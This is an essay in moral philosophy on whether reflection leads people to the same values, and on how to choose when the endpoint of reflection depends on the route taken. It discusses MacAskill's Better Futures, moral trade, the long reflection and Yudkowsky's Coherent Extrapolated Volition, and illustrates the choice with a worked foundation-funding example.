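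Even people who agreed on a moral theory would have many details left to settle, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *free parameters*. Two utilitarians who value only happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind can have it, and which of an enormous range of possible experiences are best. Many of these experiences would be unlike anything humans have had. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much to trust intuitions compared with simple theories.

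Suppose there are 50 such questions, and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They have only about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on all 50. The real chance is probably higher, because people who agree on one question are often more likely to agree on the next. But common human feelings would still have to be very specific to settle every question.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) uses the labels "realist" and "anti-realist" differently. It considers what might happen when new knowledge forces people to restate their values in new terms. Someone who wants to stay alive, for example, might have to decide whether being replaced by a perfect copy counts. The essay places cases where slightly different values then lead to very different conclusions at the anti-realist end of a spectrum, and cases where very different values turn out to refer to the same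 thing at the realist end. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that readers who find realism confusing think directly about who would converge with whom. This avoids the dispute over labels, but people could all converge on a value and still be wrong about it.

They consider three possibilities: almost nobody converges with anyone else; humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems; or many humans, aliens and AI systems all converge. They think their arguments count against the second, which is a common view. If only a very precise set of values is good enough, humans won't converge on it just because they have similar brains. The arguments or experiences themselves would have to lead people to it, and they might lead other beings to it too.

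### How much depends on a narrow target?

This reasoning assumes that only a narrow range of futures is very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend that premise, which they call *no easy eutopia*, in MacAskill's essay collection *Better Futures* (2025). They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. By their measure, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

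They describe a *common-sense utopia* in which 100 billion happy people live in freedom and peace and hardly any animals suffer. If the premise is true, even this future, which many people would call close to ideal, might not be mostly great. Its inhabitants could have made a serious mistake without noticing, such as owning conscious AI systems as property or having a far smaller population than would be best.

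Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the premise with a model that multiplies the scores for several features of a future, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one very low score makes the result very low. The table compares multiplication with other ways of combining five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| How the five scores combine | Chance of more than half the maximum value |
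|---|---|
| Average of independent scores | 50% |
| Product of independent scores | 0.08% |
| Product of scores that are always equal | 13% |

The last row represents a society that tends to get everything right or everything wrong. Real societies probably fall between the last two rows, since people wise enough to treat AI systems well may also make better decisions about population. So even if the value of a future is a product, the size of the target depends a good deal on whether a society's mistakes are related. None of these models allows scores below zero, so they leave out futures worse than extinction.

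Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from a survey of moral theories. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other theories put an upper limit on value. But if a theory counts good and bad things separately, with similar limits for each, a tiny proportion of bad things can greatly reduce the total value. In a civilisation covering 10²² stars, one star system's worth of suffering could cancel half the value of everything good.

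They do find a kind of theory on which a mostly-great future is easy to reach. On this kind of theory, a future's value is the good minus the bad, capped at a fairly low limit, and only the difference that humanity makes counts. They consider it implausible, partly because it implies that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could raise a future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

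They accept that their method of measuring value would require us to hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf. But someone who thinks the guaranteed future would also be better, and not just safer to choose, has reason to reject the premise, even without a neat theory to explain why.

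The premise mainly affects how much people's disagreements matter, and has little effect on whether they will disagree. Suppose two people reflect for a thousand years and agree on 45 of 50 questions. If each question contributes equally to a future's value, each person will think the other's ideal future is 90% as good as her own. If each disagreement instead halves the value, she will think it is about 3% as good.

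MacAskill has changed his estimate of the future's expected value several times. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1% of what it could be, assuming humanity survives. The arguments for convergence and trade between people with different values led him to raise this to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. Most of his remaining optimism comes from trade, which could give groups much of what they want even if they never agree.

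### The case for optimism

Better reasoning might remove more disagreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. They quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI advisers could be better informed and less biased. If most moral disputes come from factual mistakes or from errors people would recognise once someone pointed them out, such advisers could settle most of those disputes.

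Some optimists think values would converge strongly enough that the route wouldn't matter. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes researchers who say that if they do their job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it, because different routes should lead to the same "path-independent attractor-well". A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects people to agree about slavery but not about chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The commenter argues that human brains are very similar, that people's moral views have already become closer, and that society can let individuals follow their own tastes.

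That works for ice cream, but some of the free parameters aren't private matters. A society can't let each citizen decide for herself whether AI systems have rights, or how many people should exist. The optimists therefore need convergence on these questions too, or a fair way to settle them without it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably become better than humans at moral reasoning, but they doubt that people will ask it for the right kind of help. Politicians usually choose advisers who agree with them, and ask how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. Someone might buy her partner a birthday present even if she suspects that millions of years of reflection would convince her to spend the money on strangers. An argument that would eventually persuade her may also mean nothing to her now, just as a defence of online privacy would have meant nothing to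 a Sumerian priest.

People might also choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, which could lead them toward different values even if no adviser made a factual mistake. Researchers could begin to test this with existing systems by giving people with opposed moral views either the same adviser or differently trained ones, correcting the factual errors on both sides, and measuring how much disagreement remained after several months. If people agreed only when they had the same adviser, their agreement would more likely come from the adviser than from the arguments.

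Another hopeful argument is that people will become more altruistic as they grow richer. After someone has bought everything she wants for herself, even a weak wish to help others could determine how she spends the rest. But selfish wants may have no limit, since a person could want to own ever more galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return on their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it doesn't support the hopeful view.

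Patient altruists might instead gain influence by saving while others spend. If their wealth grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%, a group that began with 1% of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 240 years. But patient people can also have selfish or mistaken aims, and others may lock in the important decisions before the 240 years are up.

### Objections and replies

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggests that if our descendants will be radically different from us, we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on average. Moorhouse replies that someone could value whatever is truly valuable, or whatever she would value after reflection, and trust that the future will head towards it. She might also need only her own part of the universe to go well, as long as nothing terrible happens elsewhere. He thinks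 the Better Futures series makes these positions harder to defend, but that they are "not totally doomed".

He also distinguishes people who want the future to remain recognisably human from those who think a great future would have to be radically different. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should happen afterwards. The first group would see a strange endpoint as a sign that something went wrong, while the second would worry more if humanity's values never changed.

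The same reader doubted that our actions could have effects lasting millions of years. Moorhouse isn't confident that they could, but thinks it plausible enough to affect our priorities. He adds that most of the subjects Forethought studies could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. This is a good reason to work on preventing a dictatorship, for example, whether or not it would last a million years, but it gives much less support to the claim that distant effects should outweigh everything else.

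Another reader in the thread raises a more practical objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader instead compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and argues that we should improve the ship. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's own account, people who aim for the island will probably miss it, whereas better institutions could reliably lead somewhere good. The reader accepts that only a narrow range of futures is near-best, so the disagreement is about what to do.

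The two approaches may recommend many of the same actions, since MacAskill also warns against committing to a particular vision of the ideal future and wants to keep options open. They could conflict if a very good future were easy to reach but hard to leave. For example, a society might design its children to be content with what it had achieved, and they would then have no reason to keep looking for something better.

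## How should one choose if the endpoint depends on the route?

Suppose Nadia is setting up a charitable foundation whose charter she can't change after signing it. If she first reflected carefully on her values, she might end up caring only about curing the sick (endpoint P), only about protecting wildlife (Q) or only about advancing knowledge (R). She puts the chances at 50%, 30% and 20%. Which endpoint she reached would depend on what she read first, and she has no reason to think one reading order is better than another.

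She is considering three policies. X spends everything on hospitals, Y divides most of the money between hospitals and nature reserves and leaves a little for research, and Z supports all three causes equally. The table scores each policy by the standards she would have at each endpoint.

| Policy | P (50%) | Q (30%) | R (20%) | Weighted average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
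| Y | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

If Nadia goes by the most likely endpoint, she chooses X. If she multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results, she chooses Y. If she wants the worst case to be as good as possible, she chooses Z.

To follow the most likely endpoint, she only has to know which policy is best under P. But the answer depends on how she divides up the endpoints. If she noticed that P has two versions, one concerned mainly with children and the other with adults, and gave each a 25% chance, Q would become the most likely endpoint and she would switch to Y. Protecting against the worst case avoids a policy that she might later consider worthless, but she would still choose Z even if R had a one-in-a-million chance. The weighted average avoids both problems because it uses both the probabilities and the scores, but it requires her to compare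 scores across endpoints.

### Can scores from different endpoints be compared?

At P, Nadia would prefer X to Y as strongly as Y to Z, since each step is worth three points. Doubling all of P's scores would describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So P's preferences don't determine how many points on its scale equal one point on R's. But the choice of scale affects the decision. X would have the highest average if P's points counted for 15% more, and Z would have the highest if R's counted for more than three times as much.

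Nadia could put the endpoints on a common scale by scoring each endpoint's worst policy 0 and its best 1. Y would still have the highest average, with 0.60 against 0.50 for X and 0.44 for Z. But Y would now also be the safest choice in the worst case, because Z is P's worst policy and would score 0 there. The scale also assumes that the stakes are equal for every endpoint, but the wrong policy might be a catastrophe by the standards of one and a slight disappointment by those of another.

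The probabilities raise a similar problem. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), Brian Tomasik considers running many kinds of reflection from many starting points and giving more weight to the endpoints that turn up most often. He points out that the frequencies would depend on the starting minds. If these were arbitrary possible minds, those that wanted to increase suffering might be about as common as those that wanted to reduce it. But most minds that had evolved in societies would probably want to reduce it, because norms against causing suffering help many societies function.

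If one of Nadia's endpoints were correct, she could treat 50% as her estimate of the chance that it was P. But if none is correct, 50% is only the share of the routes she considered that lead to P, and it's not obvious why that should give P more influence over her decision.

### Following a procedure one endorses now

Nadia could avoid these comparisons by choosing one procedure for reflection and accepting its result. The best argument for this is that if no procedure is objectively correct, she has no reason to defer to one she doesn't endorse. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this argument in their Forethought essay on convergence.

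As Carlsmith's discussion showed, Nadia may endorse several competing procedures. The rule can also become empty because, as Tomasik notes, one possible procedure for any moral view is simply to adopt that view. Someone who already wanted to fund hospitals could therefore choose a procedure that was bound to recommend funding them. Nadia could guard against this by choosing a procedure without looking at where it leads, but then she would have to accept the result even if it seemed monstrous.

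She must also decide how early in her life the procedure should start. Tomasik's informal impression is that people rarely change their basic moral views after about 25, and he says the core of his own was in place by 19. If that is typical, a procedure that starts with the adult Nadia will preserve the effects of many accidents of her adolescence. A procedure in which she hypothetically grows up again would remove those effects, but the result would depend on which ideas she met first the second time.

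### Acting only where the endpoints agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using agreement to choose the goal of an AI far more capable than any human. He didn't want its programmers to write their own moral principles into it, because those principles might be wrong. Instead, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act on these *extrapolated* wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

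In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would take account of this mistake. Other cases are harder, and Yudkowsky gives names to what makes them so:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far they conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
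- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wishes to the person as he is now.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might count for less than a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes remained unpredictable, the AI would leave options open. If they were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it would shut down safely.

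This rule is a cautious way to use partial agreement. If Nadia considered a fourth policy that scored 6, 3 and 0, all three endpoints would rank it below Y, so she could reject it without comparing their scales. But the endpoints don't all rank any two of X, Y and Z in the same order, so the rule can't help her choose among them. She could put off signing the charter, but then patients who might have been treated would go untreated.

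Yudkowsky changed part of the proposal before he finished the essay, because he came to think that rules about how much agreement to require might be too hard to change later. The AI's first task would instead be to work out what procedure people would want, and it might then replace itself with something quite different. He accepted that different first versions could lead to different final ones, "each of them optimal under their own criterion", and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect which one people got. He was content with this as long as the result was a good place to live.

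Tomasik considers the lack of a unique result a main problem with the proposal. Whether it is one depends largely on the possible results. If people would be glad to live under any of them, it matters little if something as minor as a bird determines which one they get. But if some would be terrible, somebody has to decide which results are good enough.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. He saw that this could let people in the present block later moral progress. Even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, so a judge from that time might have rejected a society we consider much better than her own. The judge would have to tell a moral disaster from moral progress she didn't yet understand, which is much the same problem the AI was meant to solve.

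His argument for consulting everyone doesn't depend on all the endpoints agreeing. He imagines terrorists who, while trying to write such an AI, ask themselves what advice they would give an opponent doing the same. They would want him to allow for the possibility that he was badly wrong and to include everyone's wishes, theirs among them, rather than follow his own principles. They then have reason to follow that advice themselves. This is a fair way for opponents to choose a procedure, but they still need to settle who counts as "everyone". Tomasik asks why it should mean only humans alive today, and objects that a process based on discussing moral arguments leaves out animals.

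### Moral trade

People who disagree can also bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the analogy of a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because he cares about them more than their owners do. In a *moral trade*, at least one side trades because it thinks doing so will make the world better. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops dropping litter.

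The gains from trade can be very large when people value different things. Suppose two groups each own half of every one of 100 galaxies. The first cares only about what happens in the Milky Way, and the second values all 100 equally. Each starts with half of what it wants. If the first group trades its share of the other 99 galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets everything it wants and the second group gets 99% of what it wants.

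If both groups valued every galaxy equally but wanted to use them differently, no exchange of this kind would help. They might still find a use that satisfied both. For example, if one group valued pleasure and the other valued wisdom, they could create people who are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such combinations are less likely when each group wants to produce as much as possible of something very specific. Similar values can also make trade harder. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

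Nadia could try to settle her own choice by imagining a negotiation between P, Q and R. *Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If they would all get 0 without one, the product is 7 × 5 × 1 = 35 for Y and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for Z, so Z wins. If she gives each endpoint bargaining power equal to its probability, the comparison becomes

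7^0.5 × 5^0.3 × 1^0.2 ≈ 4.3 for Y, and 4^0.5 × 4^0.3 × 4^0.2 = 4 for Z,

so Y wins. X has a product of 0 either way, because Q and R gain nothing from it.

This method avoids the problem of comparing scales. If Nadia doubled all of R's scores, every policy's result would rise by the same factor, so their order wouldn't change. But the method depends on what each endpoint would get without a deal. If R could get 1 anyway, it would gain nothing from Y, and Z would win even with the unequal bargaining power. Real negotiators may have a fallback that everyone can observe, but Nadia's endpoints are imaginary, so she has to decide what their fallbacks are.

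When real people bargain, the result also depends on power and timing. Someone who wants a comfortable home and then as many galaxies as possible is easy to satisfy while he is poor. Once he has every comfort, he will bargain for galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will bargain for the right values. Under majority rule, a majority that cares little about an activity could ban it even if a minority values it enormously.

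### The problem of threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. If he refuses, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she gets resources that he could have used for something good. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

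Even a few such threats could do great harm if a small amount of bad can outweigh a much larger amount of good. If resources spent on carrying out threats did 99 times as much harm as they could otherwise do good, spending 1% of all resources this way would cancel the good done with the other 99%. People with the best values might also be the least willing to make threats, and so might lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

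Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make trade easier by finding mutually beneficial deals and enforcing contracts. But the ability to make binding commitments could also make threats more credible. They think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented them. They say they haven't studied the problem closely and that there is little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them. Their optimism about trade is therefore much better supported if the problem of threats has been solved.

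Tomasik accepts that compromise may be the best realistic outcome. But compromise reflects bargaining power, and animals have none except through the people who sympathise with them. So he supports compromise, but he thinks that treating its result as right would come too close to saying that might makes right.

### Delaying irreversible choices

If Nadia could wait until she had finished reflecting, she could choose the policy that suited the endpoint she reached. Her average score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.3, compared with 5.2 if she chose Y now. Waiting would be worthwhile by this measure if the delay itself lowered her average score by less than 2.1 points.

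Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity do something similar. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes it, people would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to an acceptable level. They would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before taking ambitious steps they might be unable to undo, such as settling space. Ord has suggested this *long reflection* could last centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

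One argument for a long reflection, from an interview passage collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, is that earlier generations made terrible moral errors without noticing, so we are probably making some too. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that some of the best uses of advanced technology may be so strange that nobody would try them without careful thought.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks the proposal is dangerous. The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument at length. He says irreversible change comes from many people's small choices as well as from a few dramatic decisions. When the small choices push in the same direction, they add up within decades to a change that society could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government much more intrusive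 than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would also get used to a static society and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might never end.

One participant in the discussion replies that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as people keep searching for the truth and avoid irreversible ones. Another answers that these changes differ only in how hard they are to reverse, since with enough effort and coordination people might undo almost anything except extinction. A participant also doubts that people would fund Alzheimer's research yet spend a thousand years forbidding anyone to live past 120 while philosophers consider whether ageing should end.

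Hanson's objection is strong against a plan to hold nearly everything still, but much weaker against delaying a few identifiable decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, because society could keep changing in other ways. Forbidding fewer actions would require less enforcement, but it would also do less to keep the future open. The values of the people reflecting could drift for the reasons Hanson gives, and by the time they decided about the stars, they might have lost interest in options we would want them to consider.

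Even successful reflection would affect events only if people acted on it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* separates persuading people to reflect before making large changes from getting them to follow the conclusions. The second may be harder, because people who agree to wait don't yet know what they will have to give up.

MacAskill's later essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) puts less weight on a single period of reflection. He uses *viatopia* to mean a stopping point from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. People lost in the wilderness can likewise climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. A long reflection is one form viatopia might take. He contrasts this aim with designing an ideal society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time,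 which gives little guidance when many arise together.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

Most of these would be useful at any of Nadia's endpoints, so viatopia has some of the appeal of acting only where those endpoints agree. But its aims can conflict. MacAskill wants the arrangement to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which again raises Hanson's worry that it might last too long. If endpoints depend on the route, people also need to decide what makes an argument better before they can tell whether better arguments are winning.

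### Keeping one's present values

Nadia could also ignore her possible endpoints and choose the policy she prefers now. Tomasik gives the best case for this when he discusses what people should do after learning that different genes, experiences or teachers would have given them different moral views. He thinks it is up to them whether to move towards what other people believe or to keep their own values and cooperate with others only where this helps.

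Tomasik chooses to keep his own values. Someone could learn that she would have enjoyed elephant dung if her brain were wired differently, and still go on liking chocolate. She also couldn't escape the influence of her genes and history, because without them she wouldn't exist as a person with values. Tomasik therefore doesn't think every accidental influence is a bias to remove.

If there are moral facts, though, other people's opinions may be evidence about them, as Vavova's discussion of Cohen suggests. If there are none, it is hard to see why the accidental origin of Nadia's views should move her towards other people's, since those are accidental too. The average opinion in her country might depend on which side won a war three centuries ago, so adopting it would replace the effects of her own history with those of the war.

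She may still have reasons to compromise. If she cares about treating people fairly, she may not want to impose on them a preference she wouldn't have if she had gone to a different school. She may also have to compromise in order to cooperate with them. These reasons come from her existing values, so she can compromise without believing that the compromise is correct.

The main objection is that keeping one's present values can mean keeping one's mistakes. A slaveholder could also say that his upbringing made him who he is, and his values, unlike a taste for chocolate, have victims. Nadia can reduce this risk by correcting factual errors and listening to the people her choices affect, but she would then be doing some of the reflection she meant to avoid. A more defensible version lets her values change but does not require her to adopt values merely because she would hold them at some imagined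 endpoint.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

Waiting raises Nadia's average score to 7.3. A pill that made her care only about curing the sick would let her choose X and score 10 for certain, but few people would think that taking it solved her problem. She wants more than to be satisfied with the result, and it seems to matter how she came to have the values by which she judges it.

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes three ways people's values can change. People may *replace* a value, as when Anna stops eating meat because she has come to think animals matter morally. They may *develop* a new value alongside their old ones, as when Bob comes to value compassion as well as courage. Or they may *refine* a value, as when Clara, who used to think honesty meant not saying false things, decides it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

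Ammann considers a change genuine only if it affects how the person reasons and acts, and if it could have gone differently. Clara might have refined her idea of honesty by deciding that white lies were acceptable. If she could have developed in only one way, she would just have been bringing out a value she already held in hidden form. Similarly, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to support a strong state because it prevents violence.

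On this account, every genuine change of values is path-dependent. So the fact that Nadia could have ended up with different values can't by itself make her change illegitimate. Otherwise, no genuine change could be legitimate. Ammann also argues that people can't avoid such changes. Nobody is born with an opinion about every possible situation, so when people meet something really new, they have to form values they didn't have before.

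A critic could say that only superficial values change, and that someone who learns to love poetry has perhaps just found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann accepts that some values are more deeply rooted than others, but this doesn't show that the deepest ones never change.

The philosopher Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration*, which Ammann summarises, suggests one way to distinguish learning to love poetry from taking the pill. An aspiring person tries to acquire a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. She might want to enjoy fine cooking, or to become courageous, because she has what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". As she learns more, she better understands why that good is worth valuing, and she can change course if it disappoints her. The pill would give Nadia a new value without this gradual understanding.

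Aspiration also helps with Carlsmith's novel that turns its readers into egoists, because an altruist who picks it up by chance hasn't guided herself towards egoism. But aspiration can't be necessary for a legitimate change. A man who goes to a meeting to heckle may hear a speech that makes him ashamed of his prejudices, and few people would call that change illegitimate just because he didn't seek it. Aspiration isn't sufficient either, since someone may join a cult because she sees something good in its members' serenity, then work for years to share it while the leaders hide what members give up for it.

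These cases suggest asking whether the person could understand how the change was happening and still accept it, and whether she could have stopped it. The speech passes this test, but the cult fails because it depends on concealment. Yudkowsky's advice to an opponent suggests a second test, which is that people should avoid any method of changing minds that they would object to if the other side used it. Neither test depends on where the person ends up, so people with opposed values could agree to both. But the tests may rule out too little. Someone who knows exactly how the egoist novel works, and would let her opponents recommend novels too, might still regret how it changed her.

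Nadia could apply such tests before weighing her endpoints. Suppose half of P's 50% came from routes where a hospital's fundraisers had manipulated her. If she discards those routes, the probabilities become about 33% for P, 40% for Q and 27% for R. Y then has the highest average, at 4.6, against 4 for Z and 3.3 for X. Y is also the best policy by the standards of Q, which is now the most likely endpoint. Z still has the best worst case. Bargaining in which each endpoint's power equals its probability favoured Y before, but now favours Z by 4 to about 3.6.
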